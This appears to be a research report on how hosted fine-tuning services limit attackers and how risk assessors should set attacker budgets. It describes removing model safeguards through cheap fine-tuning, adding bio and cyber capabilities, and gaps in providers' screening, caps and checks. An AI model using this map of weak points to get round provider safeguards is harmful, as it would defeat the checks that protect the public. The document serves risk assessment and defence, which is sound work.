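# Hosted fine-tuning limits and the attacker budget assumed in AI risk assessments

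## What an attacker budget is and how hosted fine-tuning works

Fine-tuning is the further training of a finished AI model on a small, chosen set of examples. A language model's weights are a very large collection of numbers that determine how it answers a prompt. To fine-tune the model, someone supplies prompts paired with the answers they want, and a training program adjusts the weights so that the model's answers move closer to the supplied ones. Most customers do this for routine purposes, such as producing reports in a fixed format, sorting emails more reliably or translating specialist vocabulary.

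Some developers sell fine-tuning as a service on closed models, whose weights they do not publish. In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads training examples, and the provider trains the model on its own machines and then uses the altered model to answer the customer's prompts. The customer never receives a copy of the altered model.

Customers can also use fine-tuning to make a model more dangerous, by training it to stop refusing harmful requests or trying to teach it harmful skills. Providers therefore screen the uploaded data, cap the training settings, test the finished model and ban accounts. Anyone assessing a model's risk before release has to judge how much these limits hinder an attacker. In practice, that means deciding how much money, computing power, data, skill and time to assume an attacker can use.

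### Hosted models and downloadable ones

An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download and retrain without the provider's involvement. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026), which the social enterprise Concordia AI wrote with the Chinese developer Z.AI, describes releasing a model's weights as irreversible, since a developer can publish a closed model later but cannot take back a published one. Anyone who has the weights can train the model on any data, without monitoring, for as long as they can pay for, and can share the result. The framework points out that a low-skilled user doesn't need to remove a model's safeguards, because a professional team can do it once and post the altered version for everyone to download.

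When a model is hosted, the altered weights stay on the provider's servers, so an attacker can at most share access to them, and the provider can cut that access off. The attacker also sees less of the model. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, a survey of attacks on fine-tuning by Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), separates attackers who can read and edit the weights from those who can only upload data to a service and observe the outputs.

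The service can help attackers as well as hinder them. Tuning and running the largest open-weight models takes a lot of compute and technical expertise, which is why Tse and colleagues expect well-resourced groups to account for most of the risk from these models. A hosted service supplies the machines, training software and engineering for a fee, so an attacker with money and little skill may get further with it than with a downloaded model.

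Opinions differ on how much the distinction matters once a provider offers fine-tuning. Tse and colleagues keep it but concede that fine-tuning services can override a hosted model's safeguards. In the Stanford HAI policy brief *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), researchers from several American universities and IBM argued that closed models with a fine-tuning service come much closer to open ones in risk. Their evidence came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, and the checks OpenAI ran at the time. Judging whether today's limits do better requires evidence about each limit, which in turn requires knowing where in the process each one acts.

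### One job from upload to use

OpenAI's service is a convenient example because the company documents each step, although it will close the service to new jobs on 6 January 2027, according to OpenAI's *Deprecations*. Hosted fine-tuning continues elsewhere. Microsoft told customers that from April 2026 it would be the only provider still fine-tuning two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini.

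The customer starts by writing training examples. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of 10 and recommends starting with 50, and OpenAI reports seeing improvements with 50 to 100. Limiting the quantity of data therefore does little to stop a modification that needs so few examples.

Next the customer uploads the file, which goes through data screening, an automatic check of the training examples before training starts. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, written when GPT-4o was the company's leading tunable model, describes a typical design. Software rates the data for violence, sexual content, hate and self-harm. If it finds harmful content above a severity threshold, which customers cannot change, the job fails. The customer learns which categories caused the failure, and Microsoft does not charge for the attempt.

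Two figures describe how well a check like this works. Its detection rate is the share of malicious jobs it flags, and its false-positive rate is the share of legitimate jobs it flags. A provider can usually raise the detection rate by making the check stricter, but this also turns away more honest customers, so neither figure means much without the other.

The customer then picks a model and a training method from those on offer. The provider may limit which models a customer can tune, how much data one job can contain or how long the training runs. In supervised fine-tuning, the ordinary method, the customer supplies example answers. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the customer supplies a grader that scores the model's own answers, and training pushes the model towards answers that score well. OpenAI also lets a customer start a job from a model that an earlier job produced. An assessor who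 treats a cap on one job as a cap on the attacker will therefore be wrong if the attacker can run several jobs in a row.

The provider updates the weights on its own machines, out of the customer's sight, and then runs a finished-model check, which is safety testing of the tuned model before the customer may use it. OpenAI scores the model's behaviour in 13 categories, including harassment, self-harm instructions and advice on committing illicit acts, and blocks the model if too many test answers fail in any one of them. Microsoft simulates a conversation with the model and looks for harmful replies. Both companies tell the customer which categories failed and allow another try.

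If the model passes, the customer sends it prompts using its identifier, as they would with an untuned model. The provider handles every prompt and answer, so it can look for signs of abuse and close the account. Of the four limits, only a ban can take effect at any time, even months after training. A ban also cuts off the attacker's access to the tuned model, which no one can do with a downloaded model.

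### The attacker budget

An attacker budget is the money, compute, data, skill, time and accounts that an attacker can put into modifying a model. Compute means processing time on the specialised chips that train models. Accounts matter because attackers use a hosted service as customers, and an attacker with ten accounts can do more than an attacker with one.

OpenAI gave an unusually explicit example of an attacker budget when it released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) assumed an attacker with technical expertise and strong training infrastructure who could collect specialist data and spend a seven-figure dollar sum on compute. They set an upper bound by assuming that the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch. They do not mention accounts, because no one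 needs an account to modify a downloaded model.

Most assessors are vaguer. In *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project on open-weight models, Zhang (2026) collected the descriptions of attackers in twelve developers' safety policies and found unexplained labels such as "low-skilled" and "well-resourced". Zhang proposes describing every attacker by six attributes: technical sophistication, knowledge of the harmful field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. These map fairly well onto the components above, with technical sophistication and knowledge of the harmful field both falling under skill. Zhang also distinguishes attackers who own their infrastructure from those who use facilities through a third party that can withdraw access. This distinction is especially useful here because a customer of a fine-tuning service is always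 in the second group.

The assumed attacker budget determines how hard evaluators try to make a model dangerous before release. If the assumed attacker can fine-tune the model, evaluators should do the same instead of only testing prompts, and should spend about as much on it as the attacker could. For example, OpenAI trained gpt-oss to be as dangerous as it could manage in biology and cybersecurity, then compared the result with o3, a closed model it had already judged to be below its "High" risk threshold. The modified gpt-oss performed worse than o3 overall, which contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the original model.

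Evaluators often need a helpful-only model for this work, a version that does not refuse requests, so that they can measure what the model could do without safeguards. If they spend too little on the evaluation, they will underestimate its capabilities. Zhang cites work by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, which found that models succeeded more often at cyberattack tasks when evaluators let them generate more text, so evaluations with low text limits had understated what an attacker could achieve.

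For a hosted model, the assessor begins with a starting budget, which makes no allowance for the service's limits. The assessor then reduces it to account for those limits. This reduction is the discount, and what remains is the assumed budget, which the risk assessment uses. If the discount is undeserved, evaluators stop too early to measure the model that a real attacker could produce. But a developer who refuses a deserved discount may withhold a useful service over attacks that no customer could carry out.

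### When a limit changes the assessment

Whether a discount is deserved depends on three quantities for each component of the budget: what the attacker has, what the service allows, and what the modification needs. The attacker can use the smaller of the first two. The attack is feasible if, for every component, that usable amount covers the need:

min(what the attacker has, what the service allows) ≥ what the modification needs

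A limit is binding if it stops an attacker from using some of the resources they have, counted over all their jobs and accounts. A binding limit makes a feasible attack infeasible only if the attack needs more than the service allows but no more than the attacker has. An open-weight model has no service limit, so the attacker can use all the resources they have.

The table applies the condition to compute alone. All the dollar figures are invented.

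| Attacker has | Service allows | Modification needs | Usable | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 in total | $100 | $20,000 | Feasible; the limit binds but changes nothing |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 in total | $500,000 | $20,000 | Infeasible because of the limit |
| $1,000,000 | $20,000 per job, 30 jobs in sequence | $500,000 | $600,000 | Feasible again |
| $5,000 | $20,000 in total | $500,000 | $5,000 | Infeasible with or without the limit |

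The attacker in the last row would have failed anyway, so the provider gets no credit for stopping them. The third row applies only if each job continues from the model the previous job produced and the effects of training accumulate. An assessor would have to check both conditions for the service in question.

Not all limits are plain quantities. Data screening restricts the kind of data more than the amount, so for data, "what the service allows" means the amount of suitable data that gets past the screen. A check on the finished model makes the attacker try more times, which takes time and money, and bans use up accounts. The components of the budget can partly substitute for one another, since money buys compute and more time can make up for less skill. The attack is therefore feasible if any workable combination fits within the usable amounts, and an assessor who tests only one combination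 may miss a less demanding one.

### Removing safeguards and adding capabilities

The budget an attacker needs depends heavily on what they want to change. The goal may be safeguard removal, which means training a model to stop refusing harmful requests it can already answer, or capability addition, which means training it to do harmful things it could not do before.

The gpt-oss tests include one low score caused by refusal and another caused by a lack of ability. On a written biology test called Gryphon Free Response, the released model scored 0.0 because it refused to answer, so the score did not measure how much it knew. After OpenAI trained it further, it beat the score of human experts, though some of that gain came from added biological skill. When asked to find mistakes in laboratory protocols, the model tried but was not good enough, and it had no hidden ability for further training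 to uncover. It remained below the experts even after Wallace and colleagues gave it extra training aimed at that skill, using OpenAI's own training software and a large budget.

Removing safeguards is generally cheaper than adding a capability. A Stanford HAI brief reported that researchers had removed many of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through the hosted service for less than a dollar, and explained that the tuning exposed behaviour already present in the model without adding any. Adding a capability can require specialist data, long training and people who know the field well enough to judge the results. A cap on job size like those in the table could therefore stop someone from teaching a model a difficult laboratory skill but not from switching off its refusals.

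Content checks, by contrast, may catch attempts to remove safeguards more readily than fine-tuning that adds dangerous skills. Data screening and finished-model checks look for harmful text, which attempts to remove safeguards would probably involve. Wallace and colleagues note that dangerous skills in biology and cybersecurity are dual-use and can be a by-product of training on ordinary science or security work. Such data may contain nothing that a harm filter would flag. A single discount for all "fine-tuning attacks" is therefore likely to be wrong for at least one of these two kinds.

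As models improve, a skill that an attacker would once have had to add may already be present behind the model's refusals. Tse and colleagues cite evidence that the gap in dangerous capability between a model with its safeguards and the same model without them widens with scale. A provider that assumed a smaller attacker budget for last year's model because it capped training size may find that the cap protects much less on the successor. Testing a helpful-only version of the new model would show this, since anyone who manages to remove the safeguards can get whatever that version can do.

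## Setting the starting budget before any discount

If the starting budget is too small, an assessor can judge every limit correctly and still test a weaker model than a real attacker could produce. Although anyone can download gpt-oss, OpenAI's 2025 study of it is a useful starting point because it includes a figure for the attacker's compute.

### The attacker in the gpt-oss study

Wallace and colleagues wanted to estimate what the most sophisticated attackers could do with the model. They assumed a skilled attacker with a compute budget of "7 figures USD in GPU hours" (time on AI chips) and the infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the reward-based method behind reinforcement fine-tuning.

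This figure leaves a lot open. Seven figures could mean one million dollars or nearly ten million. It covers chip time only, although the researchers acknowledge that assembling some of the biology data probably took more expertise than a novice would have. They set no deadline for the attacker, and they don't report what their own training runs cost. Anyone who borrows this budget for a hosted model has to fill in the gaps:

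| Component | Attacker in the gpt-oss study | What an assessor of a hosted model must settle |
|---|---|---|
| Compute | Seven-figure dollar sum | How much training that sum buys on a model of a different size |
| Other money | No figure | Salaries, data collection and the provider's fees |
| Data | Can collect specialist data | How much, and in which fields |
| Skill | Technical expertise, but cannot train a comparable model from scratch | Whether the service supplies skills the attacker lacks |
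| Time | No figure | How many months the attacker will persist |
| Accounts | Needs none | How many the attacker can open and keep |

The assumption that the attacker can't train a comparable model from scratch matters more than the dollar figure. An attacker who could do that would have little reason to modify OpenAI's model, so no limit on fine-tuning would stop them. But this upper limit on the attacker's resources depends on the model. A leading closed model costs much more to build than gpt-oss did, so some attackers who could afford to build a model like gpt-oss would still have to modify the closed model. For them, a seven-figure budget may be too low.

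### What the budget bought

The researchers trained for both goals an attacker might have. To remove safeguards, they produced a version of gpt-oss in 2025 that refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general ability. To add capabilities, they trained the model further in biology and, separately, in cybersecurity.

They tested biology with four sets of questions and compared the results with those of human experts. On multiple-choice questions about practical know-how that specialists rarely write down, the experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time. On a test of finding errors in laboratory protocols, a strong expert scored 54%. Experts scored about 20% on Gryphon Free Response, which requires long written answers about the stages of creating a biological threat. For the last set, the new TroubleshootingBench, scientists with PhDs wrote questions about 52 protocols that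 they had used and that were not available online.

The modified gpt-oss beat OpenAI's closed model o3 by one point on a test of practical know-how and trailed it on the other three tests. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risk, helped run four more tests, on which the two models performed about equally on average. The modified gpt-oss was weaker overall, but the gap varied by test.

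According to Wallace and colleagues, most of the improvement in biology came from ending refusals and from the model's use of a web browser, so an assessor can't attribute all of the improvement to a million-dollar budget. Removing safeguards is cheap, so an attacker with far less compute would still keep the gain from ending refusals.

The cybersecurity training achieved much less. The researchers used capture-the-flag challenges, puzzles in which the solver breaks into a system to find hidden text, and held back the professional-level ones for testing. They also built five simulated networks in which the model had to complete a multi-step attack. The training raised the score on the professional challenges slightly, but the gain was within the margin of error. On the simulated networks, every model scored 0% unless it received hints.

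This is partly because gpt-oss had never refused the cybersecurity tasks, so removing refusals gained nothing. Browsing produced useful information only 4% of the time. Most failures were general, such as losing track of time, struggling with tools or giving up on a promising approach too early. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on long tasks with tools, and further training on security did little to fix these weaknesses.

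The researchers also tried supervised fine-tuning on successful solutions from a stronger internal model and saw no improvement. None of their additional techniques added more than four percentage points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

Little evidence supports a large discount for cyberattacks when a service offers only supervised fine-tuning. That evidence comes from one model in the summer of 2025, with only 264 training challenges in total. Wallace and colleagues list small training sets and simple tools among the reasons they may have fallen short of the model's maximum ability. A newer model with different weaknesses might gain a lot from the same method.

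Attackers can also spend money on running the model, giving it repeated attempts at a task. The researchers estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries per challenge to solve 75% of the professional set. They thought a well-funded group might accept that when privately searching published code for flaws, but it would probably deter someone trying to stay hidden on a live system. A starting budget that counts only training costs leaves out this spending.

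### Unequal budgets in the comparison

OpenAI based its conclusions partly on comparisons with other models, and the attackers in those comparisons did not all have the same resources. It tested three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, without any malicious training, and acknowledges that this underestimates what they could do in the worst case.

For o3, the evaluators used a helpful-only version in biology and the ordinary version in cybersecurity, where it refused only 0.7% of the time. A helpful-only model represents an attacker who gets past every refusal but doesn't train the model further. This is a reasonable stand-in if customers can only send prompts, but if the provider also sells fine-tuning, it leaves out whatever customers might add through training.

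OpenAI found that modified gpt-oss was weaker than o3, but it had given gpt-oss extensive further training and o3 none. That comparison was enough for OpenAI to decide whether releasing gpt-oss would add much danger to what already existed. It doesn't show how dangerous a hosted model as capable as o3 would become if an attacker spent the same sum on training it further.

### What official guidance asks for

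Official guidance mostly describes the attacker in words rather than in numbers. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has published two drafts of NIST AI 800-1, its voluntary guidance on deliberate misuse. The July 2024 draft, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*, warns that "allowing fine-tuning via API can significantly limit options to prevent jailbreaking". An API is the interface through which a customer's software reaches the hosted model, and jailbreaking means getting a model to behave in ways its designer tried to prevent.

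In the same sentence, NIST warned that sharing a model's weights limits the developer's options for monitoring and responding to misuse. A provider that offers fine-tuning may lose much of its ability to make the model refuse, but it can still watch what customers do and close their accounts. An assessor who follows this reasoning would be sceptical of any discount that relies on the model's refusals and more open to one that relies on monitoring.

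For capability tests, NIST advised developers to assess what an attacker could achieve "given access to the weights of a model", and to account explicitly for the resulting uncertainty if evaluators put in less effort than an attacker could. Read literally, this makes the open-weight attacker the starting point for every model, including hosted ones. NIST's advice on red teams, which test safeguards by trying to defeat them, is less strict. It suggests considering every level of access, from a limited API to the weights themselves, and finding the lowest level at which the attack works.

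The second draft, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), dropped the warning about jailbreaks from its advice on deployment. An appendix keeps a milder caution from the 2024 draft, suggesting that developers "consider when it is appropriate" to offer fine-tuning through an API. In its advice on capability tests, NIST also removed the instruction to assume access to the weights. It instead advises evaluators to get the best performance they can, including by fine-tuning the model, and to "account for that gap when interpreting evaluation results" if an attacker could spend more.

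The 2025 wording is more flexible than the 2024 wording but less helpful for choosing a starting budget. The 2024 wording requires a developer who assumes a small attacker budget because the model is hosted to explain why the attacker lacks the weights. Under the 2025 wording, the developer can assume a small budget from the start, match that attacker's effort and report no gap.

The 2025 draft describes some attackers more closely. In an appendix on chemical and biological misuse, NIST suggests profiles for an organised violent group with several members and "some funding", an individual with advanced scientific training, and a lone actor or small group with little expertise. It recommends assessing each one's scientific experience, time, access to materials and ability to use AI models, which can include "fine-tuning on private datasets". But the evaluation practices in both drafts don't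 specify a sum of money or amount of compute, so an assessor would have to decide what "some funding" means.

Both drafts also recommend a margin of safety, a buffer between the risk a developer estimates and the risk it is willing to accept. NIST suggests a larger margin where the risk is more severe or less certain, partly because attackers keep learning after a model's release. A discount makes the assessment less cautious. If an assessor takes a discount on weak evidence and then adds a margin for uncertainty, the margin may only offset the discount.

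The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, is a voluntary code that helps developers show compliance with the AI Act. Developers who accept its Safety and Security chapter commit to drawing out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant malicious actors could, with fine-tuning among the possible techniques. This ties the evaluators' effort to the attacker's, as NIST does, without putting a dollar figure on either. A developer could therefore meet the commitment with a modest test if it plausibly argues that its customers can do very little.

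Tse and colleagues' 2026 framework for open-weight models divides attackers into four tiers. Ordinary users rely on tools and tricks that others have published. Skilled developers can fine-tune a model on a single machine with publicly available tools, and professional teams have the engineering capacity for full fine-tuning. Well-resourced actors have proprietary data, along with money and compute "comparable to a developer team". The definitions contain no figures. The top tier seems stronger than OpenAI's assumed attacker, since a group with a developer's resources might be able to train a comparable model itself.

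Tse and colleagues recommend different tests depending on how a developer releases the model. Evaluators should judge an open-weight model by what a well-resourced actor could extract from it through fine-tuning, but they can judge a proprietary model as the provider intends it to run, with its refusals and monitoring in place. This distinction makes sense for a model that customers can only prompt, but it fits badly with a fine-tuning service, where the customer changes the model that the provider intended to run. Tse and colleagues don't explain which rule should apply to such a service. Testing the model as the provider intends it to run would discount the attacker budget for the service's limits before anyone had examined those limits.

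### Subtracting from the open-weight attacker or adding to a customer

Assessors can set the starting budget in two ways. They can start with an attacker who has the weights and subtract whatever the service demonstrably prevents, or start with an ordinary customer, who has one account and a modest sum to spend, and add whatever a determined attacker could plausibly bring.

With complete information, both methods should give the same answer, but they differ in how they treat things nobody has checked. Suppose, using invented figures, that a provider caps each job at $50,000 of compute, and the assessor doesn't know whether a customer can keep training the same model through a series of jobs. An assessor who starts with a $1 million attacker has to keep the full $1 million, because the attacker might be able to spend it all over twenty jobs in a row. An assessor who starts with an ordinary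 customer uses $50,000, a twentieth as much, until there is evidence that customers can do more.

The strongest argument for subtracting from the starting budget is that the developer needs evidence that a limit works before reducing the budget for it. This agrees with the 2024 draft, in which NIST advised developers to "establish reliable evidence of safeguards' effectiveness before relying on them". Each reduction is also recorded as a separate step with its evidence, so a reviewer can reject one step without redoing the whole assessment. If a limit later fails, the developer can add back the amount subtracted for it.

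The method is expensive because it requires training a model as hard as a million-dollar attacker would, and a small developer may not have the staff or software to do that. Evidence about limits is often poor, so the budget may stay high because no one has studied the service, even if the service is hard to abuse. The developer might then withhold fine-tuning from customers who would have used it harmlessly. An assessor can also set the budget too low in the final calculation by subtracting twice for limits that stop the same attackers.

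Starting with the open-weight attacker can also hide how much a hosted service helps people with money but little technical skill. An assessor who models only the strongest attacker could estimate that attacker's budget correctly and still underestimate how many people can carry out the attack.

Most people who misuse a service probably resemble its other customers more than they resemble OpenAI's assumed attacker, so an ordinary customer's budget is a better starting point for assessing them. For harms that grow with the number of people involved, such as routine fraud, modeling many weak attackers realistically may be more useful than modeling one strong attacker in detail. Starting with an ordinary customer also costs less and avoids restricting a service because of an attack that no one has the means to attempt.

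Its weakness is that anything the assessor overlooks counts as zero. An ordinary customer doesn't open extra accounts, hire a biologist or spend six months looking for gaps in a filter, so the assessor has to think of each of these to include it in the budget. A related problem, which NIST lists among the main obstacles to measuring misuse, is that malicious actors may be willing to spend more time than evaluators, or may have infrastructure and expertise that evaluators lack. Records of past abuse can't fully correct for this, because they contain only the cases the provider noticed.

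Adding to an ordinary customer's budget also hides the discount. That customer already works within the service's limits, so the starting figure assumes that those limits hold. The calculation has no step for this assumption, so nobody has to defend it. In the example above, the assessor who wrote down $50,000 had in effect applied a 95% discount without deciding to.

For severe harms, such as help with biological weapons, underestimating the attacker is the more serious error. It could mean releasing a dangerous capability that no one has measured, whereas overestimating the attacker leads to an expensive test or a service with fewer features, which the developer can correct later. Subtracting is therefore the better default when one successful attacker could do great damage, and the ordinary customer is then useful for checking how many people could succeed. For minor harms, starting with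 the customer is often good enough.

The assessor also needs different starting points for attacks that remove safeguards and attacks that add capabilities. Removing safeguards costs so little that the exact sum hardly matters, so the assessor can start by assuming that the attacker has a helpful-only model. The budget and the model both matter more when the attacker wants to add capabilities. A seven-figure budget added little to gpt-oss's cybersecurity capabilities, but an assessor can't infer from that result how much the same budget would add to a stronger model with a different training history.

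It makes sense to test the model at the full starting budget before arguing about any discount. If the model stays clearly below the developer's danger threshold after all the training that budget can buy, the developer doesn't need to claim that its fine-tuning limits work, at least for that risk. The margin needs to be clear because Wallace and colleagues found that the uncertainty on some of their tests was several percentage points wide. If the model crosses the threshold, or comes too close to tell, the decision depends on what the service lets a customer do.

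## Listing what each service allows and blocks

Before counting any limit as a constraint on attackers, an assessor needs to know which closed models customers can fine-tune, who may do so and what the provider checks. Four services matter most. OpenAI offers fine-tuning of its models directly, and Microsoft sells it through Foundry, the AI platform in its Azure cloud. Google offers fine-tuning of its Gemini models on Vertex AI, and Amazon's Bedrock offers it for a model from Anthropic, the developer of Claude.

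Providers change these terms often, so each row of the table has a date. The entries for Google and Amazon are the oldest, and an assessor should check them against both companies' current lists before relying on them.

| Service | Closed models customers can tune | Methods | Who can start a job | Date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini; GPT-4o for images; GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini until 23 October 2026 | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Existing active customers until 6 January 2027, then nobody | August 2026 |
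| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, the three GPT-4.1 models, o4-mini, GPT-5 | Supervised, preference, reinforcement | Azure customers; existing customers only for GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini; by invitation for GPT-5 | February to June 2026 |
| Google Vertex AI | Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the Flash and Flash-Lite versions of Gemini 2.0 and 2.5 | Supervised | Business customers | Late 2025 |
| Amazon Bedrock | Claude 3 Haiku | Supervised | Business customers | Late 2025 |

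Preference training, formally direct preference optimisation, is a variant in which the customer supplies a better and a worse answer to each prompt.

### The OpenAI wind-down

On 7 May 2026 OpenAI stopped accepting fine-tuning jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it also stopped accepting jobs from organisations that had not used a tuned model in the previous 60 days. The remaining customers can start new jobs until 6 January 2027. After that they can keep using their tuned models until OpenAI retires the base models they were tuned from.

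OpenAI scheduled o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano to shut down on 23 October 2026, along with their tuned versions. Tuned copies of GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model in Stanford HAI's evidence, have the same end date. But as of August 2026, the company had set no date for GPT-4.1 or GPT-4.1 mini. Someone who fine-tuned GPT-4.1 for a harmful purpose before the closure could therefore keep using it well into 2027, unless OpenAI noticed and intervened.

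OpenAI explained the shutdown in an email to developers, as reported by Sawers (2026) in *OpenAI is shutting down self-serve fine-tuning*. The company wrote that newer models follow instructions and formats much better, that prompting is now cheaper and faster, and that it was seeing "fewer use cases that require fine-tuning". These reasons are commercial, so an assessor can't conclude from them that OpenAI found the service unsafe or that it considered the service's limits adequate.

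The models on offer were already well behind OpenAI's best. OpenAI's *Model optimization* guide lists no tunable models from the GPT-5 family, although OpenAI recommends GPT-5.6 there for new work. The tunable version of GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, fifteen months before GPT-5.6 reached Microsoft customers in July 2026 (Microsoft, 2026). OpenAI has since released GPT-6 Astra, and Sawers reports that OpenAI will add no new models to the fine-tuning service before the service closes.

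This gap matters most for capability addition. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra is generally better than earlier models at staying coherent during long tasks. Trouble with long tasks was a large part of what limited gpt-oss in OpenAI's cybersecurity tests. An attacker who fine-tunes GPT-4.1 starts without that improvement.

Reinforcement fine-tuning may not make up the difference. OpenAI's *Reinforcement fine-tuning* says the method cannot improve a model that never succeeds at the task, because no attempt earns a reward. An older model may therefore not improve on a hard task where a newer one, which succeeds occasionally, could. This is advice to customers, not a measured security limit, and an attacker might still make progress on easier parts of the task.

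An attacker could also narrow the gap by training on a newer model's answers. OpenAI suggests a similar method to customers, who can train a smaller model on a large model's answers so that the smaller one performs similarly on a specific task. The newer model would still refuse openly harmful requests, so this method is more likely to transfer ordinary or dual-use skills than the most dangerous ones.

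The wind-down affects an attacker's budget mainly by making eligible accounts harder to get. In August 2024, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning now available for GPT‑4o* (2024) opened training to developers on every paid plan, at $25 per million training tokens (a token is a word or part of one). Someone with money could open several accounts and train on all of them. Since May 2026, a newcomer has had to buy, break into or work at an organisation that already qualified, and the number of such organisations can only fall.

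That is a reason to assume outsiders can use fewer accounts, but it does nothing about attackers who already qualified. The 60-day rule depends only on whether an organisation used a tuned model, whatever the purpose. A malicious customer who stayed active would have kept access, with the same money, data and training options as before. The assessor should describe one attacker with an eligible account and one without, and reduce the budget only for the one without.

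OpenAI calls the service it is closing "self-serve", so it may still make other arrangements with individual customers. In its 2024 announcement, OpenAI invited developers who wanted other kinds of customisation to contact its staff. An outside assessor can't tell how many such arrangements exist or which models they involve. OpenAI's own assessors can find out, and they should account for any private training of a new model before assuming that nobody outside the company can train it.

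### Microsoft

The most capable closed model that Microsoft lets customers fine-tune is GPT-5 (August 2025 version). Microsoft offers reinforcement fine-tuning for it by invitation only and directs interested customers to their account managers. The model was eleven months old when GPT-5.6 became available on the same platform.

Microsoft's descriptions of GPT-5 fine-tuning changed quickly. The table in Microsoft's *Customize a model with fine-tuning* listed it as a private preview, an early release to selected customers. By the end of May 2026, a Microsoft news round-up described it as "gated GA", a finished product with restricted access. An assessor who read only the fine-tuning guide would have thought the service more experimental than it was.

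Requiring an invitation can strongly limit accounts, because extra money or sign-ups don't help unless Microsoft lets the customer in. If Microsoft verifies the customer's identity and asks what the training is for, assuming a smaller budget for outside attackers may be justified. But if it invites any large customer that asks, an attacker with access to such a company faces little extra difficulty.

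Most of the other models are available to any Azure customer. Microsoft requires the Foundry Owner role to deploy a tuned model, but this controls which of a customer's employees can do so. An attacker with their own subscription could give themselves the role, so the requirement is no reason to assume a smaller attacker budget.

GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini have a narrower rule. In *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini* (2026), a Microsoft employee posting as davevoutila extended training on them for current customers only. The employee also wrote that Microsoft was their only remaining provider, but OpenAI's guide still listed GPT-4o for training on images in August 2026. Either Microsoft's claim left out image training or OpenAI's guide was out of date. An assessor would have to ask OpenAI to find out which.

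Foundry also offers training on open-weight models, including gpt-oss-20b, the smaller of OpenAI's two gpt-oss models. Microsoft's checks on those jobs don't justify assuming a smaller attacker budget, since anyone can download the same models and train them elsewhere.

In June 2026, Microsoft (2026) named Frontier Tuning as a customisation option alongside ordinary fine-tuning. An assessor of a model sold through Foundry should find out which models Frontier Tuning covers and whether it has the same checks, because the limits on one route may not apply to another.

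### Google and Amazon

In late 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, compared how eight developers protect their models. The comparison used Gemini 2.5 Pro for Google, GPT-5 for OpenAI and Claude Sonnet 4.5 for Anthropic. It found that Google allowed supervised training of five Gemini models, including 2.5 Pro. Customers could not train GPT-5 through OpenAI's public service, and the only Claude model they could train was Claude 3 Haiku, which is older and smaller than Sonnet 4.5.

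An attacker could therefore start with a much more capable model on one service than on another. Of the three developers, Google let customers train the model closest in capability to its own best, and Anthropic the furthest from its own. A developer that follows Google's approach needs good evidence that its checks work, since the tunable model may have whatever dangerous knowledge its best model has. Anthropic gets much of its protection from offering an older, smaller model.

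In May 2026 Sawers reported that Google and Amazon still offered managed fine-tuning to business customers. Google has released newer Gemini models since the 2025 comparison, so an assessor should find out whether customers can fine-tune those too. Depending on the answer, the gap could range from almost nothing to more than a year.

The other two developers with closed models were xAI and Alibaba, and the Future of Life Institute listed no fine-tuning service for those models. It did not claim to have searched every cloud platform, so this is weak evidence that no such service exists.

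### The limits and their thresholds

The four limits introduced earlier (data screening, caps on training, finished-model checks and bans) apply only after a provider has decided which models to offer and to whom. The table includes those decisions because they can affect the attacker's budget more than any of the four limits. It covers OpenAI and Microsoft, which describe their limits in the most detail of the providers in this report.

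| Limit | Stage | Budget component it could reduce | Is the threshold public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which models customers can tune | Before any job | All components, for models left out | Yes, as a list |
| Who may start a job | Before any job | Accounts | Yes at OpenAI; no stated conditions for a GPT-5 invitation at Microsoft |
| Which training methods are available | Setting up a job | Compute and skill | Yes, as a list |
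| Size of the training file | Upload | Data | Yes: 50,000 examples for reinforcement fine-tuning at OpenAI; 512 MB per file at Microsoft |
| Data screening | Before training | Data | No |
| Training settings and spending | During training | Compute | In part: Microsoft publishes a maximum batch size and a spending level at which jobs pause |
| Finished-model check | After training, before use | Time and money, through repeated attempts | No: the companies name the categories but not the pass marks |
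| Monitoring and bans | At any time | Accounts and time | No |

The published numbers are mostly the least important ones. A file of 50,000 examples is a thousand times the 50 that OpenAI suggests starting with. Microsoft caps batch size, the number of examples the model processes before each update, at 256, but this affects how training proceeds rather than how much a customer can do.

Microsoft pauses a reinforcement fine-tuning job when training and grading have cost $5,000 in total, but the customer can then resume it, and the service applies no further limit based on cost. The pause protects customers from unexpected bills and does not cap an attacker's spending, so it would be a mistake to enter $5,000 in the "service allows" column.

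Documentation can also cover some jobs and leave out others. OpenAI tells customers that it automatically screens training data before reinforcement fine-tuning, for product safety reasons, and that a file that passes can be reused without delay. Its supervised fine-tuning guide describes the check on the finished model but doesn't mention screening the data. OpenAI may well screen the data for both, but outside assessors have documentation of this only for reinforcement fine-tuning.

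Microsoft's description of its checks has a similar gap. It names GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4, and was published before Microsoft offered GPT-5. Microsoft may apply the same checks to GPT-5, perhaps in a stricter form. Until Microsoft confirms this, an assessor shouldn't assume the description applies to a stronger model trained by a different method.

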